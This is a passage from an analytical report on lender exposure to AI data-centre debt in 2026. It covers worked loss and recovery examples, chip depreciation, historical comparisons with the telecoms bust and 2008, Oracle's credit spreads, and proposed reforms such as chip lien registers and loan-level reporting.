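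Landlords would lose rent as leases ended. Meta's first lease at Hyperion runs until 2033, so a slump in 2027 would not empty that campus for six years. Neoclouds could lose revenue sooner. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan last three years on average, so its customers could leave or demand lower prices well before the loan matures.

An SPV or neocloud that lost its tenant could still pay its lenders for a while. Project loans often require the borrower to keep several months of payments in a reserve account, and an exit fee or guarantee may provide more money. After a missed payment, the lenders might agree to wait, since an empty data centre is hard to sell in a slump. If the borrower filed for bankruptcy, American law would automatically stop them from seizing the collateral without the court's permission, and competing liens could delay them further.

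New credit could tighten before any borrower missed a payment. A developer whose construction loan falls due in 2027 will need to refinance it then, even if its tenant has signed a long lease. Existing long-term bonds and committed credit lines would protect some borrowers, but investors have no obligation to buy new bonds. *Memory Scarcity* calls Western AI investment "pro-cyclical" because it depends on confident investors, who would withdraw just as competition became harder. By contrast, it describes Chinese investment as insensitive to confidence because the state supports it. That contrast is probably too sharp, since governments can also withdraw support from a costly project, but the description of Western finance is convincing.

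### Who bears the loss on one site?

Suppose an SPV owes $8 billion on a data centre that cost $10 billion. The tenant leaves, no one else wants the space at the old rent, and the lenders sell the site for $4 billion. The owners lose their $2 billion, and the lenders lose $4 billion, half of what they were owed.

If the tenant had guaranteed a value of $7 billion, it would pay the $3 billion difference, and the lenders would recover 87.5%. The site would still be worth $6 billion less than it cost, but the tenant would bear $3 billion of that loss, the owners $2 billion and the lenders $1 billion.

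The guarantee is worth less if the tenant is in trouble too. If the tenant goes bankrupt and pays its unsecured creditors 40 cents on the dollar, the lenders collect $1.2 billion of the $3 billion:

| | Site sells for | Tenant pays | Lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $4 billion | nothing | 50% |
| Guarantee from a healthy tenant | $4 billion | $3 billion | 87.5% |
| Guarantee from a bankrupt tenant | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | 65% |

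Losses may differ more between lenders than these averages suggest. If $5 billion of the debt is repaid before the other $3 billion, a $4 billion sale without a guarantee gives the senior lenders 80% of their money and the junior lenders nothing. With the full guarantee, the senior lenders get everything back and the junior lenders get two thirds.

Delay also costs money. If the lenders could earn 6% elsewhere and need two years to sell the site, the $4 billion is worth only about $3.6 billion to them at the start of those two years, a recovery of about 45%. They may also have to pay for security, maintenance and property tax while they wait.

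### What would the chips sell for?

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost $25,000 to $40,000 in early 2026, according to R&D World. A lender selling thousands of used chips at once would get less for each.

Estimates of how long the chips last differ. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, says technical estimates have converged on one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips would last one or two years, and three at most. This is thin evidence. Cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100 in 2025, five years after its launch, and Moody's puts the life of the main computing equipment at four to six years. But if the one-to-three-year estimate is right, CoreWeave's five-year loan will outlast the chips that secure it.

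A chip can also lose most of its value while it still works. Nvidia's newer GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, according to Princeton CITP. Suppose a new chip does 4.5 times the work of an old one that cost $30,000. If the new chip costs $60,000, a sensible buyer would pay at most about $13,300 for the old one, or 44% of its original price. If the new chip costs only $30,000, the limit falls to about $6,700, or 22%. The old chip also uses more electricity for each task, which lowers its value further.

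That calculation assumes buyers can get the new chip. A shortage like the one Anthropic faced in the third quarter of 2026 supports the price of old chips. But lenders would mostly sell after demand had fallen, when the shortage would probably be over, so resale prices from a boom are a poor guide to what they would recover. Resale guarantees from a chip maker help if it can honour many of them at once.

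Lenders could rent out the chips instead of selling them, but if rental prices fell, their income after costs would fall faster. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, is in use 70% of the time, and costs $5,000 a year in power, space and staff. It earns about $12,300 a year and leaves about $7,300 after costs. If the rental price halves, it earns about $6,100 and leaves about $1,100, almost 85% less than before.

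### Do buildings and power connections hold their value?

Buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips, and in 2026 power was scarce. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a bubble, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Even half of that growth would require many more sites with power, so a lender could probably find a buyer for a well-located site.

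But a forecast like this assumes much of the demand that a lender would worry about losing. In a slump, companies that had reserved extra capacity during the shortage would release it, and many powered sites could come up for sale at the same time. Some halls would also need expensive work, because newer chips require more power and cooling in the same space. A remote campus built for one tenant would be harder to sell than a smaller site near a city.

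A lender with a claim on a whole data centre would have most of its collateral in equipment. By the rule of thumb in the January BIS paper, a $10 billion data centre consists of $2.5 billion of buildings and $7.5 billion of servers and other equipment. If the buildings keep 80% of their value and the equipment 20%, the site is worth $3.5 billion, which would repay 44% of an $8 billion loan. The 50% recovery in the earlier example is therefore not especially pessimistic for such a loan. Hyperion's lenders have no claim on Meta's servers, but their collateral will not lose value as quickly.

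### What the BIS model measures

Graph 11.B in the BIS chapter comes from its model of companies competing for the AI market. It shows the AI sector's net economic surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt service, for total AI capex of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The bad scenario assumes a 50% drop in productivity. Some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs also break up, and indebted companies have to sell assets quickly.

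Rungcharoenkitkul developed the model, which the BIS published in full in July as *The AI investment race* (2026). Companies in the model overspend because each ignores how its spending hurts its rivals' chances. The paper estimates that the sector invests about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if lower prices attract few extra customers.

Debt increases the losses when AI revenues disappoint because AI hardware has few other uses. A company selling surplus chips on its own may get a reasonable price, but if several sell at once, the likeliest buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. A company without debt can wait for prices to recover, while one with a loan to repay may have to sell when prices are low. If a company fails, it can damage others that own its shares or depend on its orders, especially if a few large companies dominate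 this network of shareholdings and orders.

None of this gives an estimate of credit losses. Suppose the sector spends $3 trillion, $1 trillion of it borrowed, and gets back only $2 trillion before interest. The $1 trillion shortfall could fall entirely on the shareholders of hyperscalers, which can repay their debts from advertising and other businesses. Lenders would then lose nothing. But lenders could also lose money when the sector as a whole is profitable, if the companies that fell behind their competitors defaulted.

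Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that a boom would have to multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7 to justify the investment in AI. They then assumed a 50% chance of such a boom in each of two years. If the two years are independent, the chance of no boom in either is 25%. This figure follows from their assumption and, like the BIS scenario, is not a forecast.

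Their warning that the five largest technology firms "risk bankruptcy" unless expected profits grow in line with spending also needs qualifying. It may fairly describe what would happen if the firms kept spending at this pace regardless of their profits, but they can cut capex. By PIMCO's account, four of the five hyperscalers also had barely any debt net of cash. Cutting capex would protect the firms' own bondholders at the expense of lenders to their suppliers.

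### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed, and many went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them. Equipment makers made the problem worse by lending telecoms companies the money to buy their equipment. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young broadband company. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money, and another company bought its main assets for about $42.5 million. A court later ordered Lucent to return about $188 million, plus interest, that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed.

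Lenders to larger companies also did badly. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, owed about $12 billion when it failed in 2002. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. WorldCom's bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, but the company's huge accounting fraud makes that figure a less reliable guide to the value of telecoms assets.

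The fibre later carried broadband and video traffic, and buyers who had paid very little for it could sell capacity cheaply. But the original lenders had already taken their losses. An asset's long life helps a lender only if the lender can afford to keep it until demand returns.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that an AI bust would not even leave new companies with cheap assets, because surplus chips would soon be obsolete. Their argument is about competition, but it applies equally to lenders. Fibre that sat unused for five years could still carry traffic, whereas a five-year-old chip may not earn enough to cover the cost of its electricity. Buildings and power connections are more like fibre.

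AI lenders have two advantages over the telecoms lenders. Most of the new fibre was unused when the bust began, while AI companies were still short of capacity in late 2026. Hyperscalers also have far more money than Winstar or Global Crossing did. The comparison is therefore most useful for neoclouds and for suppliers that finance their own customers, and much less useful for bonds that Alphabet or Microsoft must repay.

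### How far does the comparison with 2008 hold?

The ECB's study of AI debt, as Lichtenberg describes it, found five similarities with the years before 2008. Companies have obligations that work like debt but do not appear as debt, and some of their revenue comes from customers they finance. Bond investors may not believe their credit ratings, some loans outlast the assets they pay for, and leverage is growing outside banks.

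In December 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet to prevent downgrades and forced sales. The ECB expects something similar to happen more slowly to hyperscalers if their earnings disappoint, with the debt gradually appearing in their accounts. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and owes $150 billion, or 1.5 times its earnings. If $75 billion of leases and guarantees are then added to its debt and its earnings fall to $75 billion, it will owe three times its earnings, even without selling new bonds.

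The similarity to subprime mortgages is weaker on size. FT Chinese's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that US private credit came to about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of American subprime mortgages before the crisis. But the US economy has grown since then. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, subprime loans were worth 10.9% of GDP in 2006, so a collapse of private credit would do roughly half as much direct damage.

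Even that comparison is imperfect, because most private credit has nothing to do with AI. The $1.3 trillion of public AI debt and private data-centre deals is close to the subprime total in dollars but only about 4% of US GDP, and hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses owe much of it.

The way lenders fund themselves matters more than either total, because short-term borrowing forced many of the sales in 2008. According to Ara, the ECB says that private credit has low debt and mostly long-term funding, which is less exposed to panic, and that euro area banks are significantly less exposed to private credit than they were to subprime. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says banks could still suffer through their links with non-banks, even though their direct exposure to AI assets is not material.

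Ratings are a more serious worry. The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis blamed rating agencies for much of it. Hyperscalers often have ratings of AA- or higher, and the ECB cautions that agencies may be relying on assumptions about revenue and leverage that will not hold. Still, an agency that overrates Alphabet is overrating a company with enormous profits, whereas before the 2008 crisis agencies gave their highest rating to securities made from loans that many borrowers could not afford.

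### What bond and insurance prices implied in late 2026

Investors had become very worried about Oracle by December. Its five-year CDS spread reached a record 384.87 basis points on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $385,000 a year. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, put the spread at around 300 basis points in mid-November and under 60 a year earlier.

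Traders often estimate a rough yearly chance of default by dividing the spread by the share of the loan that lenders would lose in a default. If that share is 60%, Oracle's spread of about 3.85% implies a 6.4% chance of default each year, or about 27% over five years. The spread a year earlier implied a five-year chance of about 5%.

The true probability is almost certainly lower, because sellers of insurance want to be compensated for taking risk, and banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords may buy Oracle CDS as protection, which raises the price. In March, the BIS attributed rising CDS spreads to both the large supply of new debt and doubts about whether the projects would be profitable. But a sixfold rise in one year is hard to explain by supply alone.

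Oracle's bonds were under similar pressure. BriefTea reports that those due in 2031 yielded 8.47% after news that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. At that yield, a five-year bond paying 5% interest is worth about 86 cents on the dollar. Interest rates had also risen, so doubts about Oracle would not explain the whole discount.

Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex in the first quarter of its financial year and had negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial portal. It also had $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not begun, and it did not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year. Dubitsky calculates that OpenAI accounts for nearly $300 billion, or about 45%, of the $664 billion of future revenue that Oracle has under contract.

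Dubitsky also thinks Oracle's rating is six notches too high. He is not neutral, having argued since December 2025 that Oracle would lose its investment-grade status, but S&P has since moved part of the way towards his view. He reports that an $18 billion loan for Jupiter, an Oracle-linked data centre in New Mexico, traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. If buyers expected to recover half of the loan after a default and required no extra return for the risk, that price would imply a 20% chance of default. Dubitsky calls the price near distressed, though traders usually use "distressed" for lower prices.

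The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default also reached a record in late November (Duprey, 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record*). Most hyperscalers looked much healthier. Moody's analysts wrote in July that credit metrics were "still very strong for most of these companies" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*), though they saw a material shift in the companies' balance sheets. The business school IESE found in May that even Alphabet and Meta had to pay extra to sell so much debt, but that Oracle was under more pressure.

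The strain showed little sign of spreading to other borrowers. In a November letter to members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, wrote that hyperscalers had raised their own borrowing costs by selling bonds, but that the effects on similar corporate bonds were small and temporary. She expected AI companies to issue much more debt and could not say how markets would absorb it. In a Bank of America survey cited in CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

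Oracle's spread rose about 325 points over the year, enough by itself to raise the average spread of the 14 AI companies in the BIS's June graph by 23 points.

### A contained loss or a wider credit freeze

Losses could stay within a small part of the financial system. If OpenAI shrank while Anthropic and the largest hyperscalers kept growing, shareholders in OpenAI and the weaker neoclouds would lose the most. Some lenders with loans secured by chips would lose much of their money, but the financial system as a whole could manage the losses. For example, losing half the value of the chip-backed loans that CoreWeave arranged between March and August 2026 would cost lenders about $7 billion. Landlords with hyperscalers as tenants would still receive their rent, and other companies might take over some of the empty space.

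This outcome requires the rich tenants to remain so and to keep paying for sites they no longer need. Lenders would also have to be able to wait, as closed-end funds can, and construction loans would have to fall due gradually enough for the remaining lenders to refinance them.

Oracle could make a problem at OpenAI much larger. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords, whose lenders relied on Oracle's credit rating. One more downgrade by S&P would take Oracle's bonds below investment grade, and some funds and insurers might then have to sell them under their own rules. The buyers would have to come from the smaller high-yield bond market, where other companies might then have to pay more to borrow.

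A wider freeze would probably need a second shock, such as a slump in demand that hurt several hyperscalers at once or a sharp rise in interest rates. Hyperscalers would cut orders while guarantees came due, and investors would demand higher rates from every company connected to AI. Private credit funds with losses on data centres might then stop making new loans of any kind. The BIS notes that smaller companies, which provide a large share of new jobs, rely increasingly on such funds. A manufacturer with no connection to AI could therefore lose access to credit.

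Prices in late 2026 fit the contained outcome better, because they show severe doubts about a few borrowers and only mild doubts about the rest. But prices can change quickly, as Oracle's did. Central banks might also have less freedom to help than in March 2020, when inflation was low. By November 2026 higher energy prices had pushed inflation up, and the ECB reported that the major central banks were already raising interest rates.

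## What would let lenders and supervisors see the risk?

Most of what the BIS recommended in June would help banks and funds survive losses on AI debt. Only its call for detailed reporting would do much to help supervisors find debt that companies keep off their balance sheets. None of its proposals would be enough to catch a borrower that pledged the same chips twice, because that requires records identifying the chips.

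### What the BIS recommended

The BIS's advice covers hedge funds and private credit as well as AI financing, so several of its proposals have little to do with data centres.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it reveal hidden data-centre debt? | Would it reveal double pledging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption of Basel III | Make every country apply the agreed minimum standards for banks' capital and liquidity | Hardly | No |
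| Comparable rules for non-banks | Hold funds and other non-banks to strict standards where they take risks like a bank's | If the rules require reporting | Hardly |
| Minimum haircuts on securities financing | Limit how much anyone can borrow against bonds or shares | No | No |
| Tighter liquidity rules for open-ended funds | Make funds keep enough cash or saleable assets to repay investors who leave | No | No |
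| More central clearing | Put a clearing house between the two sides of more trades, to guarantee payment | No | No |
| Detailed reporting | Tell supervisors about non-banks' leverage, their links with banks and their private credit loans | Yes | Only if the reports identify the collateral |

A haircut is the gap between a security's market value and what a lender will advance against it. If the minimum haircut is 10%, a hedge fund with $100 million of data-centre bonds can borrow at most $90 million against them, and the bonds will cover the loan unless they fall by more than 10%. A minimum haircut would limit borrowing against bonds like Hyperion's, but it would not affect loans against chips, which are not securities. Central clearing would not cover those loans either. A clearing house has a record of every trade it guarantees, but it needs standard contracts, and lenders negotiate each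 data-centre loan separately.

The BIS wants a mix of rules for non-banks, some based on the type of firm and others on the type of activity. For example, a reporting rule for private credit funds would miss an insurer that bought a data centre's debt directly, but a rule for anyone who lends more than $100 million against computing equipment would cover both the funds and the insurer.

Supervisors learn more from detailed reports. Suppose two funds each lend $80 million against the same $100 million of chips. If each reports only "$80 million, AI infrastructure, secured", a supervisor sees $160 million of ordinary loans. If the reports also name the borrower, the supervisor can see that one company owes both loans and can ask what secures them. Only a list of the chips securing each loan would show that the collateral is the same. The BIS asked for "granular" reporting of private credit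 but did not say whether that should include collateral.

### Reforms aimed at the problem itself

#### Fuller notes on leases and guarantees

In July the Bank of England wrote that the risk of off-balance-sheet AI debt depends on its terms, especially the quality of the leases and guarantees behind it. Companies could publish these terms without any change to the tests for what counts as a liability. For each large site, a note could give:

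- the first date on which the tenant can leave, and the fee for leaving
- the rent for each optional renewal
- the guarantee's threshold for every year, and any conditions on payment
- the debt of the company that owns the site

Meta has published only some of this information for Hyperion. A table of guarantees by year would also show investors how many could fall due at once.

The tenant already has these figures, so the cost would be small. But a new rule for listed companies' accounts would not cover a private developer whose tenant is also private, so that developer's lenders would have to ask for the same table themselves.

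#### Loan-level reporting

A loan-level report lists each loan in its own row, with the borrower, its owner, the tenant, any guarantor, the amount, the repayment date and the collateral. Euro area central banks have collected such data from banks since 2018 through a system called AnaCredit, but private credit funds do not report to it.

The most useful addition to reporting on AI debt would be the name of the customer whose payments ultimately support each loan. Suppose an asset manager's funds have lent $400 million to a neocloud and $300 million to a developer, and hold $200 million of securities backed by a data centre's rent. A report by sector would list these as technology, property and structured credit. If all three depend on payments from OpenAI, a column for the final customer would show a single exposure of $900 million, a total the manager itself might not have calculated. The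 Bank of England warned in July that financial firms may find it hard to know their full direct and indirect exposure to AI companies.

#### Lien records with serial numbers

Aircraft lenders have a better system than the American registers, which list claims by borrower. Since 2006, these lenders have been able to record claims on aircraft and engines in an international register that anyone can search by the manufacturer's serial number. An earlier entry normally ranks ahead of a later one, so a lender that does not register risks ranking behind one that does.

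A chip register would be much larger. The Bank of England cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2 trillion would buy 40 million chips. A database could easily hold that many entries, but operators replace failed chips all the time, and somebody would have to update the entries. Registering whole servers, which often contain eight chips, would cut the number of entries to about 5 million.

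According to the Bank of England, most AI debt so far has paid for buildings and their facilities. Mortgage records already make it hard to secretly pledge those twice, so a chip register would matter more for future loans than for existing ones.

It would not prove that a chip exists, and it would not cover customer contracts, which can be worth more to a lender than the chips. For the contracts, lenders would still have to ask the customer where it sends its payments.

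#### Independent collateral checks

An inspector hired jointly by all of a neocloud's lenders could count the equipment at every site on the same day and compare the total with the lenders' combined collateral lists. If the lists contain 60,000 chips and the inspector finds 52,000, 8,000 are missing or appear on two lists. Counting on one day also stops the borrower from moving chips between sites to satisfy each lender in turn.

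#### Contract limits on further pledges

Lenders could add terms that make it easier to find out when a borrower has broken its promise not to pledge the collateral again. The borrower could agree to let its lenders compare their collateral lists, and its parent could promise not to borrow against its shares in the SPV without telling the lenders.

These terms are the quickest of the reforms to adopt because they need no new law, but they are also the easiest for a borrower to refuse when many funds want to lend to it.

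### What British authorities have done

The Bank of England has gone furthest in examining private lenders. On 4 December 2025 it launched an exercise to explore how private markets would behave in a severe downturn (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets*, 2025). The participants include asset managers, banks, insurers and pension funds.

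The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a severe global recession lasting five years, which the Bank sent to participating firms on 19 June 2026. The firms report how they would respond, receive feedback and answer again. The second round matters because plans that make sense separately may not work together. For example, ten funds might each plan to draw on their bank credit lines while the banks plan to reduce their lending to funds.

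In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, Andrew Bailey explained that the Bank was running the stress test because private markets had never gone through an economic crisis at their current size and because it hoped to fill gaps in its data. A House of Lords committee had warned in January that there was too little data on the industry. The committee also wanted the Bank to move faster, but Bailey refused, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*. The final report is due in early 2027 (Alternative Credit Investor's *Private markets giants to contribute to BoE stress test* (2025)).

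The exercise does not pass or fail individual firms on solvency, and it does not itself change the rules. It may also reveal little about data centres. PwC's *BoE publishes private markets SWES stress scenario* (2026) describes the scenario as a supply and geopolitical shock with high inflation. Higher interest rates would hurt data-centre borrowers, but a lender could work through such a recession without considering what it would do if a data centre's AI tenant stopped paying.

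Bank of England staff separately modelled an AI slump in July. In their scenario, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe rates. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of the higher borrowing costs. British banks had already passed tests with worse economic conditions, which is reassuring about the banks. But the scenario measures damage to the economy and cannot show which lenders hold the loans. It also assumes government bond markets keep working well, and the Bank says the consequences could be more serious if they did not.

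The Bank plans to include AI risks in its regular assessments of banks and markets. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in July that it was closely examining banks' more complex risk transfers to investors.

Britain is moving in a different direction from the BIS's advice on bank capital. The BIS told governments to resist "broad-based deregulation under the umbrella of simplification". In July the Bank of England said it intended to consult on loosening limits on banks' total leverage, including by removing one buffer. In November it announced cuts to capital requirements that could let banks lend another £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). The Bank says its reforms keep British rules broadly consistent with international standards, so it is not rejecting Basel III. But banks would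 still have less capital to absorb losses that better data might reveal too late.

### Recommendations from the ECB, and who could act in America

Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, called for stronger safeguards on non-banks in a speech on 16 November 2026. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reports that he wanted authorities to consider leverage limits and minimum haircuts for hedge funds. He also said investment funds' withdrawal terms should match how quickly the funds can sell their assets. Two days later, the ECB argued in its *Financial Stability Review* for non-bank rules that protect the whole market, as well as individual firms, in times of stress.

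Vujčić complained of "opaque off-balance-sheet financing structures" for data centres, but these measures would not make the structures less opaque. Like most of the BIS's proposals, the measures would mainly limit forced sales after AI investments had lost value.

In early December the ECB also supported maintaining banks' capital buffers and its safeguards on borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). Borrower safeguards mostly limit household mortgages, so they would not affect a data-centre vehicle.

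None of this is binding on funds. The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks, but EU legislators write the rules for investment funds. The FSB, whose May report described many of the gaps in private credit data, can only make recommendations to its members.

In the United States, no single authority could carry out all the reforms. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for leases and guarantees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces them for listed companies. State legislatures control lien law, so a chip register that determined which lender ranked first would need new state laws or an act of Congress overriding existing ones. States also supervise insurers, and several federal agencies supervise banks.

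The commission's staff said in December 2025 that AI data centres raised accounting questions, but remarks by staff do not change the rules. The commission's case against Tricolor's former executives could deter other borrowers from pledging assets twice, but it came only after lenders had lost their money. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 estimate of big technology companies' commitments was more useful as an early warning, although it did not show who had lent to the owners of their data centres.

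### Would the reforms cost too much?

Detailed reports take staff and software, which would burden a small fund more than a large bank. A reporting rule that applied only to loans above $100 million would reduce this burden by exempting many smaller loans, and would still cover the largest data-centre debts.

Inspections can cost little compared with the losses they could prevent. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million a year for a loan of $2.6 billion, and that a lender that turned out to rank second would lose three quarters of its money, or $1.95 billion. The inspection would be worth its cost if it removed a risk of that loss of about one in 2,000 each year. Nobody knows the true risk for AI loans, but a cautious lender could reasonably think it is higher.

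Rules that discourage lending can also harm the wider economy. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said private credit and private equity play an "increasingly valuable role" in helping British companies invest. Vujčić said Europe needs more finance from markets, especially for new businesses. Tighter limits on funds' leverage and withdrawals could reduce their lending. Reporting and registers are less likely to, because lenders could still make any loan they choose.

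### Commercial secrecy

Borrowers have good reasons to keep loan terms private. A neocloud's rivals could use its contracts to work out its prices, and a list of its chips would show how much capacity it has.

Supervisors can collect such information without publishing it. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and private credit managers, told its members that the Bank of England would publish only combined results from its exercise and nothing about individual firms. AIMA's private credit arm supported the exercise in *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), although it called the scenario "deliberately very severe". That support was for a confidential exercise, and the industry might not accept public disclosure.

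Confidential reports to supervisors would not directly help a lender that was about to accept chips somebody else had already pledged. A register could warn the lender without revealing much. Lenders could use a shared secret key to turn each chip's serial number into a code, and send only the codes to a neutral operator. If two lenders sent the same code, the operator would alert both. Lenders that had openly agreed to share the collateral could ignore the alert, and others could stop and ask questions.

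### Would lending move somewhere else?

If one country imposed strict rules on private credit funds, managers could run their funds from another. If regulators covered funds but not insurers, insurers could make the loans instead. Stricter rules for banks after 2008 helped private credit grow in the same way.

The BIS proposes treating similar risks alike wherever they are held, which would require countries to agree. Agreement is slow, and Britain's changes to bank capital rules show that national priorities can differ even where an international standard exists. A register tied to the legal ranking of claims would be harder to avoid. Lenders in any country would want to use it, because if they didn't register a claim, another lender could register later and be paid first.

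### Can professional lenders protect themselves?

Banks, insurers and credit funds have lawyers and can refuse loans whose terms they dislike. They can already demand collateral lists, inspections and control of the customer's payments. A public register might even make them careless if they treated a clean search as proof that the collateral was sound.

But JPMorgan Chase had all of these advantages and still lost money on Tricolor. Competition also weakens lenders' position, because a borrower may choose a fund that does not insist on a full inspection over one that does, even if both funds would be better off insisting. A common rule would remove the temptation to win business by skipping inspections.

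Lenders can also only protect themselves against risks they can find out about, and even a careful fund that inspects its own chips cannot make a rival show its list of chips. Some of the losses from lenders' mistakes fall on people who invest in a fund or hold an insurer's annuities, and who usually have no say in how it checks collateral. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was also making stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.
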